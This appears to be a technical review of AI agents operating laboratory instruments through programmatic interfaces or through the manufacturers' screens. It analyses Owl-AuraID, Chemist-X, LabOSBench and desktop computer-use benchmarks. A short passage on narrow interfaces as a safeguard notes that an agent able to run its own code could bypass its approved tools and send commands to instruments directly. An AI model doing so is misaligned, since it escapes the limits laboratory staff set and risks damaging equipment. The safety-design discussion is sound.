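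Deng and colleagues' objection applies to many existing wrappers, but not to every possible one. It is strongest for live previews that the manufacturer's software displays but doesn't make available to other programs. Timing can also be a problem. Sullivan and colleagues' basic commands return a scan only once it has finished, so an agent using them could not notice halfway through that the scan was going wrong. They say support for reading unfinished scans could be added.

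### Why characterisation suffers more

Liquid handling is relatively easy to describe in commands. A program specifies a volume, a source and a destination, and a balance can check the amount. The equipment also follows a physical standard. Zhu and colleagues note that standard microplates measure 127.76 by 85.48 mm, with agreed positions for the wells, so machines from different manufacturers can exchange them.

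Operating an electron microscope takes more judgement. Guinan and colleagues focus on scanning transmission electron microscopy, in which a narrow beam of electrons scans a very thin sample. To take one good image, an operator has to correct the beam's distortions, find a useful part of the sample and decide whether the image is sharp enough. The operator also has to watch for contamination and decide when there is enough data. These choices depend on the sample, and experienced microscopists make many of them by intuition. A programmer would have to write down each decision before turning the procedure into functions.

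The microscope may also not carry out a program's commands exactly. Guinan and colleagues show a test in which a program commanded the stage, which holds the sample, to move in equal steps along one axis. The steps varied substantially in size, and the stage drifted sideways. The commanded, reported and true positions can all differ, and the errors add up over a series of moves. A program that relies on the reported position can't detect that the target has moved out of view, which an operator can see.

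Guinan and colleagues trace these problems to nearly a century of designing microscopes for human operators. They argue that the field focused on better optics, brighter beams and faster cameras, and neglected stages that move reproducibly and software for automatic data collection.

Better APIs would solve only some of these problems. An inaccurate stage would also cause trouble for an agent working through the screen, although that agent would at least have the live image. Guinan and colleagues also blame a shortage of labelled training images and scientists' distrust of models they can't interpret.

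The claim that characterisation is the main bottleneck rests mostly on researchers' experience, since nobody seems to have systematically compared access to synthesis instruments with access to measuring instruments. One clear counterexample is the Advanced Photon Source, a measurement facility where Du and colleagues describe agents that control X-ray instruments through well-defined programmatic interfaces. Like NSLS-II, it uses the shared control software EPICS. So the problem is probably worst for commercial instruments with closed software and milder where a facility controls its own software.

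### The protection a narrow interface gives

A limited set of commands can also be a safeguard, because an agent can't request an action that nobody has made available. Wall and colleagues gave their agent predefined tools instead of having it write code to control the microscope. They designed each tool so that even using it wrongly would not damage the microscope. However, the agent can't use parts of the microscope for which they provided no tools.

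Du and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the tools and devices that its role requires, and separating permission to read a value from permission to change it. They also prefer a single tool that takes an image at a given location over separate tools for the motors, shutter and detector. With the single tool, ordinary code runs the steps in a fixed order, so the agent can't get the order wrong.

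This protection doesn't stop an agent from misusing the commands it has. Dos Reis and Dravid found that language models often send correctly formatted requests with unreasonable values, such as tilting the stage to 95°, so the software also has to check the values. An agent that can run its own code on a computer connected to the instruments may also be able to bypass its approved tools and send commands directly.

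A narrow interface can also make faults harder to fix. If an image-acquisition tool fails, an agent with no other tools may be unable to tell whether the motor, shutter or detector caused the problem. Du and colleagues therefore suggest keeping lower-level access for diagnosis and setup, but treating its use as an exception.

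## How does an agent operate an instrument through its screen?

A computer-use agent operates the manufacturer's program by repeatedly looking at the screen, acting, and checking what changed. Laboratories were automating clicks long before language models could read screenshots, and some newer systems combine the older click automation with these models.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose an agent is preparing the absorption scan on the Cary spectrophotometer. The Setup window is open, and the agent has to change the end of the range from 200 to 300 nm. It could do this as follows:

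1. A program on the instrument's computer takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the goal and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model reads the instrument's state from the image. The Setup window is open, the Start field contains 800 and the Stop field still contains 200.
3. The model chooses an action, which is to replace the value in the Stop field.
4. The model links that intention to a place on the screen, for example 412 pixels from the left and 305 from the top. This step is called grounding.
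5. The program triple-clicks at that point to select the old value, then types 300.
6. The program waits for the window to update.
7. The program takes a new screenshot, and the model checks the field. If it contains 200300, the click didn't select the old value, and the agent has to correct it.

An agent that checked each of the scan's 25 or so clicks and text entries would go through the loop at least 25 times.

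*Embodied Science Agents* gives a compact formal version. At step *t*, the agent observes

*o*ₜ = {*I*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *l*ₜ}

where *I*ₜ is the image of the screen, *s*ₜ is internal information such as the position of the cursor, and *l*ₜ is the goal in words. The agent then produces a sequence of *L* clicks, key presses and text entries. If *L* is 1, it sees the result of every action before choosing the next. A larger *L* saves time, but the agent chooses the later actions from a screenshot that is already out of date.

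There are two common methods of grounding. In the first, the model gives the pixel coordinates itself. If the program halves the width and height of a large screenshot before sending it to the model, the program has to double the model's coordinates before clicking.

In the second method, another program first finds the buttons and text fields in the screenshot and labels them, so the model can pick a label instead of estimating a position. The agent in *Embodied Science Agents* uses OmniParser for this step.

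An agent also has to allow for slow responses. *Youtu-VL* (2026) tells the model, in the instructions for its mouse-and-keyboard tool, that a program may respond slowly, and suggests taking another screenshot if a window hasn't opened. Instruments can take much longer than office software. For example, a pump may need minutes to empty a chamber. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on simulated instruments, therefore lets the agent wait, as well as click, double-click, drag, type, choose from a menu, press keys and scroll.

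A screenshot is also a still image, so the agent can miss a warning that appears and disappears between two screenshots, and it needs several screenshots to tell whether a reading is steady.

The model can run on a computer other than the instrument's. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a desktop application that contains no model and sends its requests to a model the user chooses. One part of the software handles the prompts and determines when the task is complete, and another performs the clicks. A laboratory could therefore change models without rewriting the code that controls the mouse.

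UI-Mate needs no plug-in or API in the programs it operates. But much instrument software runs on Windows, and in August 2026 UI-Mate ran on macOS and Linux, with Windows support in progress.

### Macros and scripts

A macro also clicks and types, but it follows a fixed list of steps. Lab Manager's *A Scripting Approach to Automation* explains how this works in AutoIt, a scripting language with commands such as MouseClick, Send (which types text) and Sleep (which waits). A macro for the Stop field would click at a set position, type 300, wait a second and continue. If someone had moved the window, the macro would type 300 in the wrong place and continue.

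Such simple scripts can still save a lot of work. *Script-based automation of analytical instrument software tasks* (Tentarelli, Romero and Lamb, 2021) recommends them for laboratories that have several identical instruments and process their samples consistently. In these laboratories, analysts repeat the same steps many times, and the manufacturer's automation options are often limited.

Tentarelli and colleagues use scripts written in AutoHotkey, a free scripting language for Windows, to click, type and close windows. The scripts monitor instruments, help prepare lists of samples and reduce downtime. A user can start a script from a desktop icon, or Windows can start it at a scheduled time. The researchers say that people with no programming experience can write such scripts.

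The method works with software from many manufacturers because it leaves that software unchanged. *Integration of analytical instruments with computer scripting* (2013) makes the same point and adds that scripts can coordinate instruments that have no electronic connection to each other. However, a script written for one manufacturer's program is harder to reuse with another's, because the buttons will be in different places.

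Later scripts can search the screen before acting. *MUSCLE* describes software for liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture before a mass spectrometer analyses it. The user gives the script a picture of each object it needs, such as the File menu, and the script searches the screen for a match. Each instrument setting has its own script and a minimum, a maximum and a step size. An evolutionary algorithm uses these scripts to optimise the method, keeping and varying the best settings found so far. This closed experimental loop runs through the screen without a language model.

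Scripts can also read an instrument's status. *AutonoMS* controls an Agilent mass spectrometer and its sampler through pywinauto, a Python library that can find windows and buttons by name. The scripts start and stop runs and check the pressure of the sampler's vacuum pump. The two devices have separate control computers, so a program on one computer sends instructions to a program on the other.

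Wiener and colleagues took this approach furthest with their cell sorter, which measures the fluorescence of individual cells and collects the ones the user wants. Their Python script finds icons by comparing the screen with stored pictures. It also reads how many cells per second the sorter is measuring and adjusts the sample pressure accordingly. A parallel process checks for pop-up warnings and messages the user a screenshot when one appears.

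The system had processed more than 1,000 samples by publication. In a comparison on 12 samples, the manual run took 70 minutes, all of it the user's time, while the automated run took 66 minutes and needed the user for less than five.

One step used a small command-line tool instead of the mouse. For each sample, the software calculates a gate, a boundary on a graph that determines which cells to keep. A gate can have up to 60 corners. Sony, the sorter's manufacturer, provided the tool, which transfers the corners' coordinates directly. Wiener and colleagues say the script could also have drawn the gate with the mouse.

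The script occasionally failed because the screen updated more slowly than usual, an icon didn't match or a stored position was no longer correct. A person then had to perform the missing step. A language model might handle these cases itself, since it can look for a button that has moved or decide to wait longer. It can also deal with an unexpected window, although it may misinterpret it.

That flexibility takes time. The cell sorter took an average of 328 seconds per sample, 75% of which was spent measuring and sorting the cells. The remaining 82 seconds covered the robot's movements, the gate calculation and about 60 interactions with the screen. At five seconds per interaction, an agent would need about five minutes for the screen interactions alone.

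### Chemist-X: scripts from a video

A language model can also write the script. *Chemist-X* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends conditions for a chemical reaction and then tests them on automated equipment. The paper was revised in 2025 and cites code from 2024 for screen control, so that part is probably newer than the 2023 version.

Chemist-X starts with a video of a person using the equipment's software. One algorithm removes the frames in which nothing happens and keeps the important ones, called key frames. Another algorithm groups the positions of the mouse pointer in those frames to work out where the person clicked.

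The model then writes a control script in two parts. Opening the software and starting the experiment require the same clicks every time, so the model can reuse the click positions from the video. Choosing the reaction conditions is harder, because the next experiment may need a different solvent from the one in the video. For this part, Chemist-X uses optical character recognition, which converts text in an image into text that a program can process. The model matches the names on the screen with the chemicals for the experiment and writes code that clicks on them. It then combines the parts and checks the code for errors.

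Chemist-X is therefore something between a macro and a screen agent. The model adapts the script to each experiment, but in the procedure Chen and colleagues describe, it doesn't look at a new screenshot after every click.

The system was tested on iChemFoundry, an automated chemistry platform in Hangzhou, using a Suzuki coupling, a palladium-catalysed cross-coupling. The platform weighed out the ingredients, heated them at 85 °C for 16 hours under nitrogen, and moved the products to an instrument that measured the yield. It ran three batches of five recommended reactions each, with best yields of 91.6%, 98.6% and 96.5%. The best yield in a batch of five randomly chosen reactions was 51.5%.

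These yields show that the scripts could run real experiments. The comparison with random choices measures how well Chemist-X chose the conditions, not how well the scripts controlled the screen. Two recommended reactions had yields below 3%, most likely because of a poor choice of conditions rather than a wrong click.

Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation study of the click-detection method, testing it with parts removed to see how much each contributes. They chart the result but don't discuss it in the text. They also don't report how often a complete script ran without correction, which would be more useful to another laboratory.

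### A pH meter in the loop

In *Embodied Science Agents*, an agent runs pH meters and electrochemical workstations. The workstations apply a voltage to a solution and measure the response. The agent plans a small action, performs it, checks the screen for evidence that it worked, and then chooses the next action. It also reads measurements from the screen and exports data.

The laboratory used this agent in a search for the best way to remove a red dye from water with an electric current. Robot arms handled the pH probe and electrodes, and an optimisation algorithm chose the conditions. The system completed 15 rounds in about 45 hours. The share of light passing through the treated water, which rises as the dye disappears, increased from 82% to 99.7%.

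Each round needed a pH measurement and an hour of electrochemical treatment, so the screen agent must have worked repeatedly. But the result is for the whole system, and there is no separate success rate for the screen agent. Most of the improvement came in the last round, when the figure rose from 89% to 99.7%, so it reflects the search for conditions more than how reliably the agent clicked.

### Owl-AuraID: learning from a demonstration

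In March 2026, Deng and colleagues presented Owl-AuraID, a system that attempts to run measuring instruments through the screen. A researcher describes a task in ordinary language, and the system can operate instrument software, run commands, edit files and write analysis code.

Deng and colleagues first observed how agents performed on instrument software that was new to them, and describe the results as often unreliable and far from ready for routine use. They give no figures, but their explanation is plausible: instrument programs have unusual layouts, the same button may do something different after the instrument changes state, and some steps require knowledge of the measurement. Human beginners have similar problems and learn from manuals, demonstrations and supervised practice.

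Deng and colleagues considered three ways to give an agent this training. The first was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. They rejected it as the main method because it needs many recorded examples and specialised computers, and a laboratory would have to repeat it for new software or procedures.

The second approach was to put the manual into the model's prompt. They found this useful for reference but insufficient for long procedures. An instrument workflow can involve dozens of actions, and most failures occur at a few difficult points. The model may lose track of which step it is on, or fail to connect an instruction in the manual with what is on the screen.

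They chose the third method, which was to store each procedure as a skill. A skill is a reusable procedure with parameters, and the agent can run it again without any change to the model. Owl-AuraID has two types:

- Type-1 skills operate instrument software through the screen. An expert demonstrates the procedure.
- Type-2 skills analyse the data afterwards. A researcher describes the analysis in words, and the agent writes a script for it.

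To create a Type-1 skill, an expert performs the task in the manufacturer's program while Owl-AuraID records the mouse actions, key presses and changes on the screen. The system then turns the recording into a general procedure, replacing values that may change, such as a voltage, with parameters. The skill also includes state checks, which confirm that the software is ready for the next step, and branches, which specify what to do in different situations.

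The branches can capture judgements that an expert might not think to write down. In energy-dispersive spectroscopy (EDS), for example, an electron beam makes a sample emit X-rays that reveal which elements it contains. An experienced operator watches the spectrum build up, continuing if it is noisy and stopping early if it is clear, and a skill can apply the same rule.

Type-2 skills need no demonstration. A researcher might ask for a script that loads a spectrum, removes the background, finds the highest peak in a certain range and exports a graph. The researcher checks the output and asks for changes until the script works. Owl-AuraID then saves it with a description of its inputs, outputs and required software. A Type-1 skill could run the Cary scan and export the 501 values, and a Type-2 skill could then find the wavelength at which the dye absorbs most.

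Laboratories can also import skills from online repositories. An imported screen skill would presumably need changes if the laboratory had a different version of the software or different accessories.

### An electron microscope skill

Deng and colleagues' examples include a skill for scanning electron microscopy (SEM), which forms an image by moving a beam of electrons across a surface. The skill has three parameters. The accelerating voltage sets the energy of the electrons, the working distance is the gap between the final lens and the sample, and the magnification sets the size of the area in the image.

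The sketch below follows their description, but the numbers and the exact checks are invented:

```
image_sample(voltage_kV=5, working_distance_mm=8, magnification=10000)

1. Start the vacuum pump.
   Wait until the screen shows that the vacuum is ready.
2. Set the voltage and turn on the beam.
3. Find the sample in the live image and centre it.
4. Set the working distance and magnification.
5. Adjust the focus until the live image is sharp.
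   If it is still blurred after 10 adjustments, stop and call a person.
6. Start the scan. Wait until it finishes.
7. Export the image and check that the file exists.
```

A macro could do most of steps 2, 4 and 6, because the clicks are the same each time. It would have trouble with steps 3 and 5, where the right action depends on the sample. The skill specifies what the agent should achieve in those steps and when it should give up, but the model still has to interpret the image and may have to adjust the voltage or magnification if the image is poor.

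A robot has to load the sample before the skill can start. In the SEM workflow, a robot arm places the sample in the microscope's chamber, and the screen agent takes over once the chamber is closed. For absorption and fluorescence measurements, the robot uses cameras and other sensors to position a cuvette or solid sample. Deng and colleagues say the alignment is accurate to less than a millimetre, but they acknowledge that moving delicate samples between instruments is still difficult.

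After the scan, a Type-2 skill can outline the pores in the images and calculate their size distribution. The full workflow combines robotics, screen control and ordinary code, and a failure in any of them can spoil the result.

### What the demonstrations establish

Deng and colleagues present these workflows as working demonstrations, with diagrams and descriptions of what the system is designed to do, but they report no success rates for any of them. They also don't say how many times they ran each workflow, how long it took or how often a person had to help.

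The number of instruments is also unclear. The abstract gives ten categories, but the section on controlling instruments covers only five: absorption spectroscopy, fluorescence spectroscopy, SEM, EDS and micro-computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional X-ray image. The section on data analysis adds five more techniques, including infrared spectroscopy and nuclear magnetic resonance, so the ten may include five for which Owl-AuraID only analyses the data. Five is the safer figure for screen control, though it counts EDS, an accessory to the electron microscope, as a separate instrument.

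Deng and colleagues also say that the system supports "arbitrary scientific characterization software" without predefined tools, which is true in that it can click on any program. But they found agents unreliable on unfamiliar instrument software and list the need for expert demonstrations as a current limitation, so a laboratory would have to teach the system each new procedure. Newer models may need less teaching.

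Several of the same researchers later built LabOSBench, which measures agents' success on simulated instruments. Zou and colleagues explain that testing on real ones would be expensive, risky and hard to repeat. They found that agents could complete many structured steps but struggled with adjustments that depend on feedback, such as focusing. This is a reason for caution about using agents in the part of the SEM workflow that most needs them.

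### Is the screen more than a fallback?

Deng and colleagues argue that working through the screen is a natural way to automate measuring instruments, not just a substitute for a missing API. Their reasons are that many instrument programs are closed, most laboratories can't spare the engineering effort to write a wrapper, and operators rely on images that a set of commands can't fully reproduce.

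The first two reasons explain why a laboratory may have no usable API and need the screen as a fallback. Only the third could be a reason to prefer the screen to a good API.

An agent can also use images without using the manufacturer's windows. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories*, Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) gave agents camera images and let them send commands directly to motors and measuring devices. The agents had no numerical score to guide them, but with written guidance for each task, they could work out how a movement affected the image and move something to learn more when an image was ambiguous.

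*EAA* (2026) describes agents at the Advanced Photon Source that interpret images and control instruments through programmed tools. The agents focused a microscope and searched a sample for features. Deng and colleagues use focusing as one example of the screen's value. Anthropic reports a comparable case in which its model Claude adjusted a laser and used a camera to see how the beam had moved.

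These examples weaken the argument from images, although it still holds for previews and warnings that only the manufacturer's program displays.

A better argument for using the screen may be that experts can teach the agent by demonstration. A microscopist can show it a procedure in familiar software, without writing code or knowing which commands the instrument accepts. A recording of the demonstration also includes what was on the screen when the expert made each decision. However, a laboratory with an API could store the same parameters, checks and branches in code, so the screen mainly helps with capturing the procedure initially.

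For an instrument with no API, the screen may be the only practical option for now. Anthropic's standard driver doesn't yet work with these instruments, and the company is asking manufacturers to add support. The laboratory in *Embodied Science Agents* uses the screen agent only for instruments that lack an API. Its stirrer and air pump accept commands over serial connections, so the system controls them directly.

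## How reliably do agents work through instrument screens?

Agents can perform most individual steps on an instrument's screen, but they often fail to complete a whole workflow. The most direct evidence comes from LabOSBench, a set of tests on simulated instruments that Zou and colleagues published in June 2026. Their results suggest that a few steps the agent could not do at all were a bigger problem than the build-up of errors over a long procedure, which they blame for the failures.

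### The design of LabOSBench

LabOSBench consists of eight simulators that run in a web browser. Four simulate microscopes: a light microscope, a scanning probe microscope, a scanning electron microscope (SEM) and a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which sends electrons through a thin sample. The other four simulate X-ray diffraction (XRD), energy-dispersive spectroscopy (EDS), a focused ion beam (FIB) that uses charged atoms to cut a sample, and atom probe tomography (APT), which maps a sample's atoms in three dimensions.

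Zou and colleagues divided the eight workflows into 96 subtasks, in the order a scientist would do them. The SEM workflow has 12. The agent lets air into the chamber, opens and closes the door, pumps the air out, selects a sample and turns on the beam. It then sets the voltage, contrast and focus, scans the sample and saves the image. For the last subtask, it has to find parallel stripes or tubes in a larger view, zoom in, centre and sharpen them, and save another image.

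Most of the results come from testing the subtasks one at a time. The simulator starts as if all earlier steps had succeeded, and the agent has at most 50 steps to finish the subtask. Each system attempted each subtask twice, so its score for a subtask is 0, 0.5 or 1. Its score for an instrument is the average over that instrument's subtasks, and its overall score is the average over the eight instruments.

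In a second test, the agent starts at the beginning of the workflow and has to complete every subtask.

### Results on single steps

Zou and colleagues tested 12 systems on the subtasks. Some were models on their own, and others used an agentic framework, which is software around a model that adds functions such as planning and checking. The table gives the human score and the scores of some of the systems.

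| System | Type | Average subtask score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | | 0.924 |
| GTA1 with GPT-5.5 | Framework | 0.814 |
| Seed-1.6 | General model | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 0.726 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Model specialised in operating screens | 0.659 |
| Hippo Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | Framework | 0.658 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General model | 0.620 |
| VLAA-GUI with Claude Opus 4.5 | Framework | 0.456 |

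Adding a framework can raise or lower a model's score. GTA1 raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.088, while VLAA-GUI lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.164. On the scanning electron microscope, VLAA-GUI lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.333. Zou and colleagues attribute VLAA-GUI's poor results to wrong clicks, wrong adjustments and recovery attempts that were invalid for the instrument.

The scores don't support their further conclusion that general models did better overall than specialised ones. The seven general models average 0.649 and the two specialised models 0.650. Only Seed-1.6 and GPT-5.5 beat both specialised models.

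Activating and aligning parts of the instrument was the hardest category. GTA1 with GPT-5.5 scored 64% on it, compared with 94% on preparing the sample. The category includes some simple choices, such as picking a mode from a menu, so the score on actual alignment was even lower. Without GTA1, GPT-5.5 failed both attempts at aligning the scanning probe microscope's laser and both attempts at centring the light microscope's diaphragm, the opening that controls how much of the sample is lit. These subtasks require the agent to move a control, judge how the image has changed and decide whether to continue.

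Focusing was less consistent. GPT-5.5 focused the SEM in both attempts but never focused the TEM. An agent can use the focus control without producing a sharp image, so Zou and colleagues also compared the SEM images pixel by pixel with a reference. GPT-5.5's best image was closer to the reference than any other model's.

All the systems failed the same five of the 96 subtasks, including the search for stripes on the SEM and tilting the FIB's stage to 10°. The simulators or their instructions may be partly responsible. Humans scored only 0.8 on the FIB and may have failed some of the same subtasks, but their results aren't broken down by subtask.

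Two attempts is also a very small sample. An agent that succeeds at a subtask 70% of the time has a 9% chance of failing both.

### Do errors accumulate?

Zou and colleagues ran complete workflows with GPT-5.5 alone, ten times on each instrument. It succeeded in 80% of the APT runs, 70% of the EDS runs and 60% of the XRD runs, but failed every run on the other five instruments. The average across all eight instruments was 26.3%. They conclude that the gap between this figure and the subtask score of 0.726 indicates "severe error accumulation".

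A simple model can test that conclusion. If each subtask succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, a workflow of *n* subtasks succeeds with probability

*pⁿ*

For the SEM, this is 0.833¹², or about 11%. The table compares the prediction with the result for each instrument. The last column counts the subtasks that GPT-5.5 failed in both isolated attempts.

| Instrument | Subtasks | Average score | Predicted success | Actual success | Subtasks failed twice |
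|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDS | 8 | 1.000 | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| APT | 12 | 0.917 | 35% | 80% | 0 |
| XRD | 8 | 0.625 | 2% | 60% | 3 |
| SEM | 12 | 0.833 | 11% | 0% | 2 |
| Scanning probe microscope | 14 | 0.786 | 3% | 0% | 3 |
| TEM | 10 | 0.500 | 0.1% | 0% | 5 |
| Light microscope | 12 | 0.500 | 0.02% | 0% | 6 |
| FIB | 20 | 0.650 | 0.02% | 0% | 7 |

The predictions average 19%, so GPT-5.5 did slightly better overall than it would have if errors were independent. The low end-to-end average therefore isn't evidence that early mistakes made later steps harder. The predictions can be far off for individual instruments, most obviously for XRD.

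A simpler explanation for the five workflows that always failed is that each contains at least two subtasks that GPT-5.5 failed twice in isolation (last column). If an agent cannot do one step, every run fails, however good it is at the others. An average score does not distinguish steps that always fail from steps that fail occasionally. GPT-5.5's 0.833 on the SEM, for example, comes from passing ten subtasks both times and failing two both times.

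EDS fits the accumulation explanation better. GPT-5.5 passed all 16 isolated attempts but failed three of the ten complete runs. If each of the eight subtasks had a 4.4% chance of failing, about 70% of complete runs would succeed (0.956⁸ ≈ 0.70), and the agent would still pass all 16 isolated attempts about half the time. Occasional errors that two attempts per subtask are unlikely to reveal could therefore account for the whole difference.

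Neither explanation fits the XRD results. GPT-5.5 failed both isolated attempts at each of three steps, which were selecting the specimen, setting the angles and starting the scan. Yet six of the ten complete runs succeeded, and a successful run has to include all three steps. The isolated failures are unlikely to be bad luck, because a step that works 60% of the time has a 16% chance of failing twice, and the chance that three such steps all do so is about 0.4%.

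The isolated XRD subtasks must therefore have differed from the same steps in a complete run, but Zou and colleagues don't explain how. An agent that starts halfway through may lack information it would have picked up earlier. The function that skips ahead may also leave the simulator in a slightly different state than a normal run would.

### What each test is good for

Developers can test subtasks separately to find which steps need a demonstration, a better tool or a person, and test complete runs to find out whether a laboratory could leave the agent to work alone. LabOSBench's results suggest that neither kind of test should be used to predict the other. On EDS, complete runs succeeded 70% of the time despite perfect subtask scores, and on XRD they succeeded 60% of the time although three subtasks had seemed impossible when tested separately.

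Knowing where each failed run stopped would help connect the two. If the SEM runs usually stopped at the sample menu, one fix might prevent many of the failures, but if they stopped at different places, the problem would be more general. LabOSBench records these stopping points, but Zou and colleagues report only the totals.

Ten runs per instrument also leave a lot of uncertainty. An agent with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten runs about 5% of the time, so a result of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). The combined result for the five instruments, 0 out of 50, is stronger evidence and implies that their average rate is probably below 6%. For XRD, 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

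The kind of work may matter more than the number of steps. APT has as many subtasks as the SEM, but it is the workflow GPT-5.5 completed most often. The APT simulator aligns the sample by itself after one click, and the agent then chooses settings and waits. XRD consists mainly of menus and buttons, and most of the EDS workflow is opening windows that display results. The five workflows that always failed all require the agent to focus, centre or align something. The absorption scan on the Cary spectrophotometer is closer to the XRD workflow, because the user fills in fields, clicks Start and saves a file.

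### Simulators and real instruments

A simulator is easier to operate than a real instrument in several ways. In LabOSBench, an agent can choose an item from a drop-down menu in one action and load a sample by clicking a button. The software often sends a click directly to the right element of the web page instead of simulating the mouse. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the simulators cannot fully reproduce hardware delays, uncertain calibration, safety constraints or equipment failures.

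LabOSBench also leaves out chemical synthesis, robots that handle samples, and experiments that use several instruments. An agent that completed every workflow in the benchmark could still fail in a laboratory because a real stage had drifted or a pump was slow.

The agents in LabOSBench, however, had less help than a laboratory could give them. They received an instruction and screenshots, but no expert demonstration like those Owl-AuraID turns into skills. A demonstration could help an agent find an unfamiliar menu or remember the order of the steps. It might help less with alignment, where the agent still has to interpret an image that differs from the one in the recording.

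### Scientific software in general

Agents also have trouble with scientific programs that aren't connected to an instrument. In *ScienceBoard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 169 tasks in six fields, including molecular modelling, maps, astronomy and mathematical proof. The programs ran in a virtual machine with a Linux desktop, and the evaluation determined success by checking key inputs and outputs and the machine's final internal state.

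Using only screenshots, GPT-5.5 completed 18.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.6%. Humans completed 60.3%. The tasks took about nine steps on average, so the length of the procedures can't explain most of these failures.

Performance varied widely by field. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human score of 69% in biochemistry but completed only 3% of the mapping tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute the variation partly to how the software is controlled, since the biochemistry program accepts typed commands for almost everything, while the mapping and astronomy tasks depend mainly on the mouse. The other reason they give is that maps and star charts fill the screen with small visual details.

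To test the first reason, the researchers turned off the biochemistry program's command line. GPT-4o and InternVL3 then completed fewer tasks, but Qwen2.5-VL was largely unaffected.

Agents did better when they received a text description of the screen along with the image. GPT-5's success rate rose from 9.2% to 24.2%. This description, called an accessibility tree, lists the windows, buttons and fields, and operating systems provide it mainly for tools such as screen readers. Instrument software may not offer a complete tree, especially for controls it draws as images.

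Another experiment separated deciding what to do from finding the right place to click. GPT-4o completed less than 1% of tasks in four of the fields when it did both. When it only planned, and a small model called GUI-Actor found where to click, the success rate was 20.4%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result shows how an agent can have a reasonable plan and still fail almost every task because its clicks miss.

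Newer models may do better than some of these scores. For example, GPT-5.5 completed only 4% of the proof tasks, whereas Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

Orion, an agent for biomedical research that uses both the screen and a terminal, is a more successful case. In *Orion*, Ma, Trinh and colleagues describe automated pipelines of more than 300 actions in a row. If each action had an independent 1% chance of ruining the result, only about 5% of such runs would succeed (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so an agent running pipelines this long has to notice and correct its mistakes. Orion checks its outputs, debugs its workflows by looking at the results, and stores solved tasks as skills.

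Orion learned to use QuPath, a program for examining tissue images, from public tutorials. It then located and outlined breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Ma and colleagues report that it did this about as well as a human annotator and better than SAM, a general model for outlining objects in images. In another test, it spent four days exploring a large collection of cell images and wrote 52 reports, from which human reviewers selected 22 plausible hypotheses.

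Orion's results show that agents can handle long tasks and complicated scientific images. But Orion analyses existing data, so it can discard a bad outline and try again, whereas an agent's mistake at a microscope may use up beam time or damage the sample. Orion can also write Python code when clicking is awkward, which an agent confined to closed instrument software cannot do.

### General computer-use scores in late 2026

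Agents have improved much faster on ordinary desktop tasks. A common test is OSWorld-Verified, in which an agent operates a real desktop and a program checks the result. OpenAI puts human performance at 72.4%, and its GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, according to DevStyleR. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7%.

GPT-5.5 was above the human level on OSWorld-Verified but well below it on LabOSBench's subtasks and ScienceBoard, so a high score on general software is not enough to show that an agent can run an instrument.

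By August 2026, the top system on OSWorld-Verified had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code.

Developers have since moved to OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks the results, reports that the tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours and require an average of about 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 in the original. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints. An agent's partial score is the share of checkpoints it reaches, and its strict score counts only the tasks in which it reaches all of them.

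In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on Steel.dev's list, at 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict. Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others. The second-highest strict score was 32.0%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and a strict score of 13.0%. If it had missed each checkpoint independently of the others, it would almost never have reached all 27 checkpoints in a task. Its failures must have been concentrated in some tasks, much as they were in some of LabOSBench's subtasks.

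Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of response times, the model reached a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Shorter runs would matter for shared instruments that researchers book by the hour.

These scores depend partly on what counts as success. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 achieved 75.7%, lower than its 83.4% on OSWorld, which checks only the final result, possibly because an agent can reach the right result while missing some of the expected steps. On an instrument, those steps may affect the measurement. A saved image, for example, may not show whether the agent waited for the right vacuum.

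Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents often work around an interface instead of clicking through it, and that their abilities don't carry over to real screen work. The article also calls larger models and more computation a dead end, which looks doubtful given that the best strict score on OSWorld 2.0 was only 20.6% when it appeared in July. The point about workarounds is more relevant to laboratories because closed instrument software offers few workarounds.

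The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in LabOSBench are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and both companies have released several models since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements in its November 2026 models, and Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2, from the same month, has better vision. LabOSBench's scores therefore probably understate how well current agents would handle an instrument's menus and buttons. It is harder to infer from desktop tasks how well they would focus and align an instrument, because those tasks rarely require either.

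## How reliably do agents work through programmatic interfaces?

With a prepared interface, an agent doesn't have to find the right button, and recent models make simple calls to an instrument almost without error. But the agent still has to decide what to do, and it can choose the wrong experiment, put the steps in the wrong order, misread a result or carry on after finishing the task.

*EAA* reports a small test that assessed tool calls separately from the judgement behind them. The researchers gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) a dummy image-acquisition tool and asked for four images arranged in a square. Over ten trials, each model made all 40 expected calls.

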